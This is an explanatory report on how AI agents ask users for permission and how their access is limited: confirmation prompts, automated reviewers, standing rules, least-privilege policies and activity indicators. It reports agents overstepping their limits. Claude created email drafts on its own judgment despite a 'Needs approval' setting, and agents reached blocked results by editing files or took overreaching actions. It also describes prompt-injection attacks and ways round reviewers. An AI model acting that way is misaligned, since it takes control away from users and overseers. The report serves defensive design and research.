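Confirmation prompts stop some overreach but work badly when there are many of them. In one experiment, people who had to approve every action still allowed about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. In another, testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown.

### Three ways to decide

Suppose the agent filing the expense claims is about to email the hotel about a missing invoice. With a confirmation prompt, the user decides at that moment whether to allow it. With an automated reviewer, another AI model approves the email, blocks it or passes the decision to her. With a standing rule, she has already said that the agent may always send email, may never send it, or must ask first.

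Products often combine these approaches but can still give users little choice. Michael and Roesner (2026) found in *How Agents Ask for Permission* that commercial agents offer AI review as the only alternative to constant permission requests.

The differences between prompts, reviewers and standing rules matter more when nobody is watching. A prompt at 2 am has to wait until the user wakes up. A reviewer answers at once but may misjudge what the user wanted. A standing rule also applies without delay, unless the rule is to ask the user.

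### Yan's experiment

Yan (2026) compared the three methods in August in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a study with a preregistered analysis plan. The 113 participants lived in the US and didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated agent through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11, and the other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

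One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, Claude Sonnet 5 had reviewed the actions beforehand and could only allow or escalate each one. It escalated ten, including all seven cases of overreach. The third group set a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

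| | Approving every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach carried out, per person | 2.8 of 7 | 3.2 of 7 | 4.2 of 7 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The per-person figures are the instances of overreach that went ahead divided by the number of people in each group (96/34, 142/44 and 148/35). Required actions mostly went ahead under all three methods, so the groups that blocked more overreach didn't do so by refusing everything. The time for standing rules includes setting them up, and their 13-second advantage over approving everything could easily be due to chance.

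Standing rules did worst mainly because most of them still required the agent to ask. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The agent attempted 245 overreaching actions in this group (35 × 7). The rules blocked 31, allowed 15 and sent the other 199 to participants as prompts. Participants approved 133 of those 199, or 67%, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action.

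It isn't clear why they approved so many. People who had written rules may have felt that they had already been careful. The two percentages also cover slightly different situations, because anyone who had chosen "never" didn't see a prompt at all. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60% of actions went ahead even when all 245 are counted.

Every attempt to read private information in the study was overreach, so choosing "never" would not have blocked any required action. Participants couldn't have known this in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask", probably because keeping the option open seemed prudent. When the agent then asked to read private messages, 17 of those 23 agreed.

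### How much overreach did people really approve?

Yan counts an action as overreach if it goes beyond the original request, even if the participant then approves it. This is a reasonable way to compare the three methods, but a person who reads that the agent wants to buy a lounge pass and clicks "allow" may simply like the idea, and has arguably given the agent permission to do more. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which most travellers would probably find harmless or even helpful. Without that call, the approval rate in the first group falls from 40% to 32%.

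Some of the approvals don't look like changes of mind, though. Before the simulation, participants said how they wanted an assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group was prompted about an overreaching action they had earlier said "never" to, and they approved it in 24. Participants also reported feeling highly in control under all three methods, so that feeling was a poor guide to how much overreaching the agent was able to do.

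The study has other limits. No participant could lose money or data, and most finished in about 11 minutes, which is hardly long enough to tire of prompts. Yan at first assigned people to groups at random but later added participants only to the standing-rules group. The result was similar among the randomly assigned participants, with standing rules blocking 25 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, but only 16 of those people had set rules.

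In the full sample, after statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 points less overreach than requiring approval for every action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Only the 20.1-point difference remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The study gives fairly good evidence that these four broad rules protected people less than requiring approval for every action, and weaker evidence that they protected people less than the reviewer. The results don't show how well narrower rules would have worked.

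### What happens after fifty prompts

People who use agents for work see far more than 18 prompts. Most of the data comes from programmers, who adopted agents early. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

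A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness, because most of the commands are routine and a careful person would approve them too. To find out how closely people look, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous command appeared early in a session, but about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

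The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. The rate could well be higher among people protecting their own files. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss, and it is what one would expect from prompt fatigue.

Many programmers also say they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the real numbers are probably worse. One interviewee complained that "every 10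 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

But practitioners don't treat all requests alike. About three-quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of requests they didn't expect. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 58.9% would never give it access to email or other personal information. An agent couldn't handle the expense claims under those limits, because the hotel's invoice is in the user's mailbox. However, the practitioners were answering about programming agents, which seldom need anyone's email.

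Tired users also write their own rules, which are much looser than those in Yan's experiment. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. Most of these rules in effect allowed nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks switched off. People may write rules that allow everything, either before they start a job or partway through it to stop the interruptions.

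Experienced users are also more likely to approve everything automatically. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users do this in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which users stop approving each step and instead step in when something goes wrong. That may be sensible for a programmer at her desk, but she can't step in if the agent runs while she is asleep.

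### Letting an AI do the reviewing

Anthropic addresses prompt fatigue with auto mode, in which an automated reviewer checks Claude Code's actions. It became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan in more recent versions. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps, which non-programmers use too.

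In the original version, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review, and so do edits to files inside the project. For everything else, a fast filter gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the reviewer looks at it again and reasons before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving an action. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer route.

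In March Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, and the reviewer wrongly blocked only 0.4% of them. But it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to some code, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. A reviewer could misjudge the scope of consent in the same way by treating "sort out my claims" as permission to accept the optional terms on the expenses portal.

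Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on this weakness in April. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests in which the user's aim is clear but the limits, such as how much to delete, are not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped.

Part of the problem was that the reviewer never saw 36.8% of the actions, because they were edits to project files. When an agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions it did see, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. A reviewer for a computer-use agent would have a similar gap if it checked emails sent through a connector but not those the agent typed into the mail program.

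Anthropic has improved auto mode since then. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands that the testers saw (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total to 943. The safety company Apollo Research also tested auto mode for Anthropic by attacking it, and the share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

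The 89% does not show that the problem in Ji and colleagues' results is solved, because the two tests measured different things. The August commands were clearly dangerous, whereas AmPermBench's requests were ambiguous. Much ordinary overreach is ambiguous too. For example, whether an agent may write to a hotel depends on what the particular user had in mind.

In real use, among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is also weaker than it looks, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

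Tests with planted instructions show more clearly what a reviewer adds. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 720 attacks on each model. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8% when OpenAI's automated reviewer was on. Against the latest Claude models, only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode and none succeeded with it, so the reviewer added little.

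A reviewer may do better if it can see what an action does. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a system that judges a command by its effects. In the paper's tests, when the reviewer blocks a command, the surrounding software reverses the command's changes. That works for files on a computer but wouldn't retrieve an email from the hotel's inbox.

### Turning one approval into a rule

If the user approves an email to one hotel, software could save her trouble by allowing the next one automatically. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes an assistant trained to predict a user's future permission decisions, using factors identified in a user study.

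Learning from past approvals saves the most effort where people approve often, but those approvals are also the least reliable evidence of what people want. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a lasting preference. A system that learned from the testers in Anthropic's experiment would have learned to approve dangerous commands.

Even a sincere approval may not suit the next case. In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for comparing ways of involving users in permission decisions. They tested six permission assistants in three scenarios with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, a rule that suited one case didn't always suit a later one. For example, if a user lets the agent email her name and dates to a hotel, a rule allowing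 "email to hotels" would also let it send her passport number. Brigham and colleagues conclude that user input can greatly improve privacy and security, but that designers have to allow for user fatigue and no single design is best everywhere.

Yan's suggestion seems a good compromise. After several approvals for the same recipient, the software could ask the user to confirm a rule for that recipient only, while still asking about anyone new. The user then makes one deliberate decision, and the software doesn't have to infer her wishes from hurried clicks. The proposal should show what the rule would have allowed last month, since people are poor at imagining what a general rule will cover.

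### Do prompts only shift the blame?

The sceptical view that prompts exist mainly so that a developer can later tell the user she agreed has some merit. In Yan's standing-rules group, participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. A log of those approvals would make the participants look responsible for nearly all of these actions, even though some of them had said beforehand that they never wanted such actions. If people refuse only 5% of dangerous commands late in a session, the prompt is more effective at creating a record of consent than at getting the user's actual consent.

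Prompts shift blame, but they also prevent some overreach. In Yan's study, participants who were asked to approve every action stopped an average of 4.2 out of 7 overreaching actions. All 7 would have gone ahead if the agent hadn't asked. Agents that consulted the user also overreached less in AuthorizationBench, although this is only a correlation.

The gap between 59.6% in Yan's study and 13.6% in Anthropic's probably has several causes. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of everyday actions, and more than a third of what they saw was overreach, so they had reason to stay alert. Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command in a long series of technical ones. Most real prompts for a computer-use agent would fall between these two cases. Prompts that are rare and easy to understand can protect people, but the sceptic is mostly right about a constant stream of technical requests.

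Prompts also let users approve actions they want. In Yan's experiment, the reviewer escalated three required actions along with the seven overreaching ones. If it had blocked everything it was unsure about, it would have stopped all the overreach but left part of the job undone.

### Which actions deserve a prompt?

A prompt is worth showing if the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the interruption. That harm is roughly p × c × h, where p is the chance that the user doesn't want the action, c is the chance that she would notice and refuse an unwanted action, and h is the harm if it went ahead.

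Suppose one action in fifty is unwanted and would cost $100 to fix. With Anthropic's figures for c, a prompt early in a session saves an average of 0.02 × 0.17 × $100, or 34 cents. A prompt shown after 50 others saves 10 cents. If the unwanted action would cost $5,000 to fix, the same prompts save $17 and $5. The inputs other than c are invented, but they show that prompts about small matters are barely worth a click, and do more harm than good if they also make the user less attentive to prompts about large ones.

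The harm depends on the stakes, on whether the user can undo the action, and on who else it affects. For the expense claims, that might lead to the following defaults:

| Action | What could go wrong | Can she undo it? | Who else is affected? | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename receipts | A muddled folder | Yes, if the software kept the old names | Nobody | Go ahead |
| Submit a claim that matches its receipt | A mistaken claim | Yes, until her employer pays | Her employer | Go ahead, since she asked for it |
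| Email the hotel for an invoice | An unwanted message in her name | No | The hotel | Ask, unless a narrow rule covers it |
| Guess which project to charge | A false entry in the accounts | Only if somebody notices | Her employer and colleagues | Save a draft and ask |
| Open a letter from her doctor | A loss of privacy | No | Possibly the AI company, which receives the text | Block |
| Permanently delete the receipts | Lost evidence | No | Perhaps her employer | Block |

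The agent should skip the last two actions rather than ask about them, because the task doesn't require them. Asking would only give her a chance to approve them by mistake, as many of Yan's participants did with private messages. If she wants her old receipts deleted, she can start a separate task.

Confirmation prompts are weak protection for people other than the user. A user asked to approve an email to a hotel can consider how it will affect the hotel, but she may not think to do so at midnight with six other prompts on her phone. Developers shouldn't rely on the user to catch actions that could seriously harm someone else.

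Many of these questions will come up while she is asleep. The agent should then finish whatever doesn't depend on her answers and save the questions for the morning, so that she can answer them together instead of being woken for each one. Claude Code already goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and it stops if it has no way to ask. Yan also proposes a short countdown before a reversible action, during which the user can cancel. That could replace some prompts when she is at the computer, but it gives no protection overnight.

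Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sound advice as long as there are few enough reviews for people to do them properly.

### What should a prompt contain?

Yan's prompts already named the amount, the recipient or the data in plain language, and people still approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked for. Clear wording is necessary but not enough. A prompt could also point out how the action differs from the user's request. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse the action and how.

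They also found that "deny" can be ambiguous. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. When a user denies a command, she often wants the agent to find another way, but sometimes she means to reject the whole approach.

A prompt about the hotel might read:

> **Email the hotel for a missing invoice?** You asked me to file your claims, but not to contact anyone. The email will come from your address and give your name and the dates of your stay. You can't take it back once it is sent. If you say no, I'll save this claim as a draft and file the others.

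The buttons could be "Send this email", "Don't send it" and "Don't contact anyone for this task". The prompt should not highlight any button as the recommended answer, and "Send this email" should cover only this email. The surrounding software should copy the address and text into the prompt from the actual message, because an agent that has misunderstood the task may also misdescribe its next action.

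## How can an agent's access be limited to its task?

Software can keep an agent fairly close to its task when the agent works through tools with clear names and inputs, such as a "send email" tool that takes a recipient and a message. This is harder when the agent works by clicking on a screen. In both cases, someone has to set the limits before anyone knows everything the task will need.

The guiding idea is least privilege, the long-established computer security principle that a program should have only the access its job requires. Agents don't reliably follow this principle by themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

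*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists several levels at which the principle applies. For the expense claims, these include whether the agent has a tool for deleting files, whether the current step needs the mailbox, whose messages the agent may open, how much of each message it receives, and how much of its access it may pass to a helper. Phone and computer permissions mostly control only whether the agent can use the mailbox.

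The access a task requires depends partly on how the agent does it. To find a hotel invoice, an agent could send the whole mailbox to an online service that extracts invoices, or it could search for messages from the hotel. Software that checks only what the chosen plan needs might give the online service the whole mailbox, because that plan can't work with less. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, therefore argue that least privilege starts with the choice of plan. The agent should look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions the user has already granted, and ask for more only if it finds none.

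### From a user's wish to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner's *How Agents Ask for Permission* divides a permission system into three parts. First, the user states a policy, for example by choosing from a menu or typing "only read emails from the hotel". Software then turns the policy into a rule a machine can apply, such as "allow read_email if the sender is the hotel". Finally, the system checks each action the agent attempts against the rule.

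An AI model can do any of this work, but fixed program code is more reliable for the final check because it gives the same answer every time for the same action and rule. Code compares the sender with a list and doesn't interpret the message, so an email containing the words "the user has approved this" can't change the result. An AI reviewer has to infer what the user meant, and Claude Code's reviewer often went wrong at this step.

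Models are also inconsistent at writing rules. In *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2025) had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero. The average similarity between versions was only about 0.76 on a scale up to 1, and similarity was lower in meaning (0.60) than in structure (0.91). In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had models choose the smallest set of permissions for a task. Proprietary models reached only 70–83% optimality, and open-source models reached 20–34%.

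Progent, a system that checks agents' actions against written rules, enforces a bad rule as strictly as a good one. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes it because its guarantees depend on the rules being correct and complete, and people make mistakes when they write them.

A good rule can also fail because it doesn't fully reach the service that has to apply it. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user lets the agent send one summary to Alice. The software records this correctly but then issues a credential that means only "may send mail". Because the credential is valid, the mail service would deliver the summary to Bob as well. To prevent this, the credentials and checks must allow nothing in practice beyond what the user approved.

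### Twenty-one proposals and five products

Between April and June 2026, Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users set permissions for agents. They looked for three qualities: little effort for the user, formal rules (written in a logic or language precise enough to check for errors) and deterministic enforcement (the same action always gets the same answer). Twelve of the systems reduce effort, eleven have formal rules and twelve have deterministic enforcement, but none combines all three.

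Michael and Roesner think the combination is achievable, since some proposals already manage two of the three. It may be harder than that suggests, because an AI model usually has to translate the user's ordinary sentence into a formal rule, and it can get the translation wrong.

Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those allow it only between sessions. None comes with a proof that its enforcement code works as intended. Only one accounts for the possibility that users might want to keep data from the company that provides the agent.

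The researchers then tried five commercial agents in late May and early June. They set up each one with a new account, granted a few permissions where they could, gave it tasks under each available setting, and withdrew the permissions to see what changed.

| Agent | What the user could set | Who decided while it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chat) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool | The user, but sometimes an AI reviewer without notice |
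| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder | The user, when it asked |
| ChatGPT (chat) | Access to a connected account | The user, for every action covered by a permission |
| Codex | Access, and whether an AI reviewer was on | The user, or the reviewer if she had turned it on |
| ChatGPT agent mode | Nothing for its remote browser | The agent |

Claude sometimes created email drafts without asking, even when that action was set to "Needs approval". The browser's log showed that Claude had marked the request as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude said it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced this behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. A user who picks "Needs approval" expects to decide for herself, even if an unsent draft does little harm and a request to write an email arguably covers creating one.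 The only stricter setting was "Blocked".

In Cowork, a user who had let the agent read or delete files in a folder couldn't take that permission back. New sessions started without it, but when the researchers reopened an old session, the agent still had the permission, even though a notice in the app suggested otherwise. The only permanent remedies they found were the operating system's own controls, where available, and uninstalling the app. If a user let a session delete old receipts in June and reopened it in November, the agent could still be able to delete receipts.

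ChatGPT's agent mode worked in a remote browser for which the researchers could not set a policy. There it took actions without asking, such as opening Gmail, that needed permission in the ordinary chat. Codex was more transparent. Its AI reviewer was off by default, and a user who turned it on could turn it off again at any time but could not enable it for only some tools.

Anthropic has since become more open about its reviewer. In August, its training material still listed the same three settings for connectors. Hartherz noted in *Claude*, a short guide for developers, that "Needs approval" counts as allowed when auto mode is on. By September, Anthropic described a prompt for using Claude in shared channels. Its "Allow" option openly starts the work in auto mode, and another option is called "Allow with review". It is unclear whether the chatbot still creates drafts unasked. Neither company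 appears to have announced a change to Cowork's folder access or to ChatGPT's remote browser.

### Sandboxes, separate accounts and lists

A sandbox is the crudest limit. If it contains only a copy of the receipts folder, the agent can't open a doctor's letter stored elsewhere on the laptop, whatever it or an attacker decides. But the task also requires the mailbox and the claims portal, which are on other companies' servers, and the sandbox doesn't limit what the agent does there once it can sign in. Gong and colleagues add that sandboxes tend to allow or forbid an operation regardless of the circumstances, although deleting a file may be right in one task and disastrous in another.

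Microsoft's Windows preview gives each agent a separate standard account, which has no administrator rights. As of December 2025, agents in the workspace could request access to six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. For each agent, the user can choose "Allow always", "Ask every time" or "Never allow", and can change this choice later.

Microsoft says agents' privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", but a single permission covering six folders isn't very granular. A user's receipts and doctor's letters may both be in Documents, and the permission lets the agent change files as well as read them. The agent can also use any program installed for all users and any folder that all users can open. A careful user could limit this access by moving private files out of the six folders and installing sensitive programs only for herself,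 but few people will do this before having an agent file their expenses.

A list of allowed sites gives the agent narrower access. Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* describes two choices, "Allow this action" and "Always allow actions on this site", and says that Claude asks about every action on some websites. If the user chooses the second option only for the claims portal, the agent can work there overnight but must ask before doing anything at her bank. Access to a whole site is still far too broad for webmail.

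### Access that runs out

Permissions can also expire. The user might give the agent a token that works until 6 am, so that a forgotten session can't read her mail months later. Some systems keep the user's credentials away from the agent. Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope holds them itself and forwards only the requests that the user's permissions cover, so an attacker who takes over the agent doesn't get her credentials. Zhou and Zhang describe a token whose permissions an agent can reduce, but not extend, before passing it to a helper.

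A valid token isn't always enough, because permission can depend on what has already happened. Suppose the portal times out just after the agent submits the hotel claim. The agent tries again, and the employer receives two claims, each within the agent's permission. Two helpers with permission to file one claim each could cause the same problem. The usual remedy is to keep one shared count and give every attempt at the same operation the same identifier, so the portal can recognise a duplicate. Zhou and Zhang point out that this is less reliable with agents, because an agent may reword the request, split it or switch tools after a timeout, and the identifiers then no longer match.

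Revocation has similar limits. If the user wakes at 2:15 and withdraws the agent's access, the agent may keep what it has already copied, and this doesn't cancel a claim that the portal is already processing. Expiry and revocation limit how long an agent can do damage, but other controls have to prevent a single bad action at 2:10.

### Rules written for one task

The most precise limits come from rules written for the particular task. In Shi, He and colleagues' *Progent* (2025), a policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the inputs the agent gives it. An AI model writes the first policy from the user's request, before it has seen any text an attacker could have planted. Fixed code then checks each tool call, applying "forbid" rules first, then "allow" rules, and blocking anything that matches neither. The agent gets a message explaining any refusal and can try another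 way.

Written loosely in this form, a policy for the expense claims might be:

```
forbid  delete_file
allow   read_file      if the folder is "Receipts/last month"
allow   search_email   if the sender is the hotel or the rail company
allow   read_email     if the sender is the hotel or the rail company
allow   submit_claim   if the amount is at most $400 and a receipt is attached
allow   save_draft
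```

The agent now makes three requests:

- It submits a claim for a $180 hotel room with the receipt attached. This matches the rule for submit_claim, so the claim goes ahead.
- It tries to open a letter from the user's doctor that contains the word "invoice". No rule allows messages from that sender, so the code blocks the request. A planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox would fail too, because the policy has no rule for sending email.
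- It discovers that the booking company, not the hotel, sent the missing invoice, and tries to open that message. The code blocks this as well, though the user would almost certainly have agreed. The agent can only save the claim as a draft.

The policy can also be too permissive. It doesn't mention projects, so the agent could guess which project to charge and the code would let the claim through. A wrong guess would be worse than the blocked invoice, because nothing would alert the user to it.

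Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in what the agents read. With Progent, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agents completed about as many of their proper tasks as before. Without updates to the first policy, the share fell to 2.5%. On another benchmark, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still worked used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

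Those tests used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Claude Sonnet 4 was already much more resistant to the attacks, and Progent reduced their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%. The absolute reduction for a current model is therefore probably smaller than it was for GPT-4o.

MiniScope calculates permissions instead of having a model choose them. It uses the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail already define, counts a scope as more sensitive if it covers more tools, and has a solver find the least sensitive set that covers the agent's plan. This adds 1–6% to the running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the user had to confirm between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. MiniScope can't limit access more finely than the scopes do, so if the user lets the agent read email, it doesn't prevent the agent from reading the wrong email.

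Gong and colleagues' CSAgent has each app's developers write the rules, since they can use a stronger model and correct its mistakes before anyone runs an agent. The rules depend on the purpose of an action. For example, deleting a file that the user named might require checking its location, while deleting files in a general clean-up might require checking that a backup exists. When the user makes a request, a model matches it to one of the predefined purposes, and fixed code checks the conditions for that purpose.

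On AgentDojo, CSAgent cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.0%. It also cut the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed while under attack from 53.8% to 35.5%. On tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, completion fell from 64.8% to 18.1%. Much of the loss occurred because CSAgent treated email and web pages as untrusted and blocked actions that depended on them. This would constantly obstruct an agent that relies on emailed invoices. The test also ended each task at the first blocked action, whereas in real use the agent could ask the user or try another route. Across three benchmarks, task success fell by an average of 9.3%.

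Most of these figures measure resistance to attackers, but agents in AuthorizationBench overreached more under ordinary pressure than under planted instructions. A rule against opening the doctor's letter works regardless of why the agent tries to open it. Gong and colleagues came closer to testing ordinary overreach on two other benchmarks, where they paired users' requests with actions that didn't fit them. CSAgent let through 0.11% of those actions on one benchmark and 1.21% on the other. Real overreach, such as a plausible guess at a project code, is often less obvious than those constructed mismatches.

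Clicks are also hard to limit. Progent can check a call such as "submit_claim, $180", but a click at a point on the screen has no amount or recipient to check, and Shi and colleagues leave agents that click to future work. CSAgent handles clicks by looking up which button or field is at that point and applying the rules for what it does. Gong and colleagues generated those rules with software that analysed the source code of Android apps. The company that makes an old expenses portal could do the same with its own code, but the user can't.

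### When the task needs something nobody foresaw

The booking company's invoice illustrates the main objection to limiting an agent's access to its task. If the user grants only the access she can foresee the agent needing, it gets stuck on ordinary surprises, but granting extra access to cover them gives up least privilege.

One approach is to give the agent few permissions at first and let it request more. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends this. But an attacker's email can also prompt the agent to request more access. Progent addresses this by comparing each proposed policy with the current one. If the new policy allows only tool calls that the current one already allows, it takes effect at once. Otherwise it needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical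 questions, makes the comparison, so a model can't pass off a wider policy as a narrower one.

For example, restricting the agent to messages from one hotel would need no approval, but adding the booking company would. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates widened the policy, few enough for a person to consider each one properly when someone is available. Overnight, the software can refuse every widening and leave the affected claims as drafts. Of the settings that needed no person, refusing every widening let the fewest attacks through.

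Zhou and Zhang suggest authorizing the work in stages, starting with limited exploration. Before the user goes to bed, the agent could look at the senders and subject lines of last month's mail without opening any messages. It would probably notice the booking company and could ask about it while she is there to answer. They also distinguish evidence from authority. The agent can learn from a booking confirmation which company issued the invoice, but that doesn't give it permission to read the company's messages. Permission has to come from the user or a rule she has already approved, such as one covering any company named in her hotel bookings.

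Another approach splits the agent into a planning model, which decides what to do but never reads text an attacker could have written, and a second model, which reads that text but can't act. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to computer-use agents. The planner writes the whole plan before either model has looked at the screen, with branches for the different situations that might arise. The average plan is 213 lines of code with about 40 branches. As the plan runs, the second model answers questions such as "is a cookie banner visible?", and ordinary code uses the answers to pick the branch.

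If an agent makes its plan before it sees the screen, a planted instruction can't add a step to that plan. But agents designed this way perform worse. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, they kept at most 57% of the performance of ordinary agents with leading models. An attacker can also still influence which branch of the plan the agent takes. For example, an advertisement made to look like a cookie banner can lead the agent to a malicious site, because the plan already included clicking on cookie banners.

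*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) describes an agent whose planner can see part of the screen. Software covers everything by default and uncovers mainly what the website's operator or the program controls, such as menus and buttons. Emails and reviews generally stay covered. If the planner needs a value from a covered area, software first checks it against a trusted source that the value can't influence. For example, a hotel's address might have to match one in the user's contacts. On one benchmark, this agent completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the design by Foerster and colleagues, and no attack succeeded.

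That is a large improvement, and it suggests that much of the performance loss can be avoided without giving up security. The result assumes that the user has listed her trusted sites and contacts in advance and that nobody has hacked them. A booking company she has never dealt with would be on neither list, so the agent might still have to leave that claim for the morning. Keeping attackers' text away from the planner also doesn't stop the planner from making bad decisions of its own, so it still needs rules about what it may submit.

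## What should users be able to see while an agent works?

Even an agent with narrow access will sometimes start something its user would want to stop, and she can stop it only if she notices in time. But most people don't want to watch an agent work, and those who try soon miss things. So a good display has to keep users informed even if they only glance at it a few times.

| What the user gets | Which unawareness it removes | Attention it costs | Main weakness |
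|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent indicator | Of the activity | Almost none | She stops noticing a sign that is always on |
| Notifications | Of the activity, and sometimes of the capability | A few seconds each | She may be asleep |
| Plan shown in advance | Of the actions, before they happen | A minute or two, once | The agent may depart from it |
| Live view | Of the actions, as they happen | All of it, for as long as she watches | Too much happens too fast |
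| Pause, takeover and stop | None | None until she needs them | She has to know when to use them |

Developers can add a stop button fairly easily. But Passi and Singh point out in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to pause it.

### Indicators and notifications

Claude Code makes it obvious when it is operating apps on a Mac. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, a notification reading "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop" appears the first time Claude uses the computer in each turn, and another appears when it finishes. While it works, Claude also hides the user's other apps, except the window where she gives it instructions.

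Background modes are more discreet. Codex moves its own cursor, which wiggles while the model is thinking and takes its colour from the desktop wallpaper (MacStories, *OpenAI’s New Codex App Has the Best ‘Computer Use’ Feature*). Hermes does not always show a cursor, but when it does, each agent has a separate one, so a user can tell two simultaneous jobs apart (Nous Research). But a cursor is useful only to someone who is looking at that screen, and an agent on a cloud computer shows no cursor on the user's own screen.

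An indicator in the menu bar or on the user's phone would cover more cases. It should name the agent and the task and have a stop button. People may stop noticing an indicator that always looks the same, so it could change when the agent moves from reading to altering something, or is waiting for the user. On a shared computer, everyone who uses it should see the indicator.

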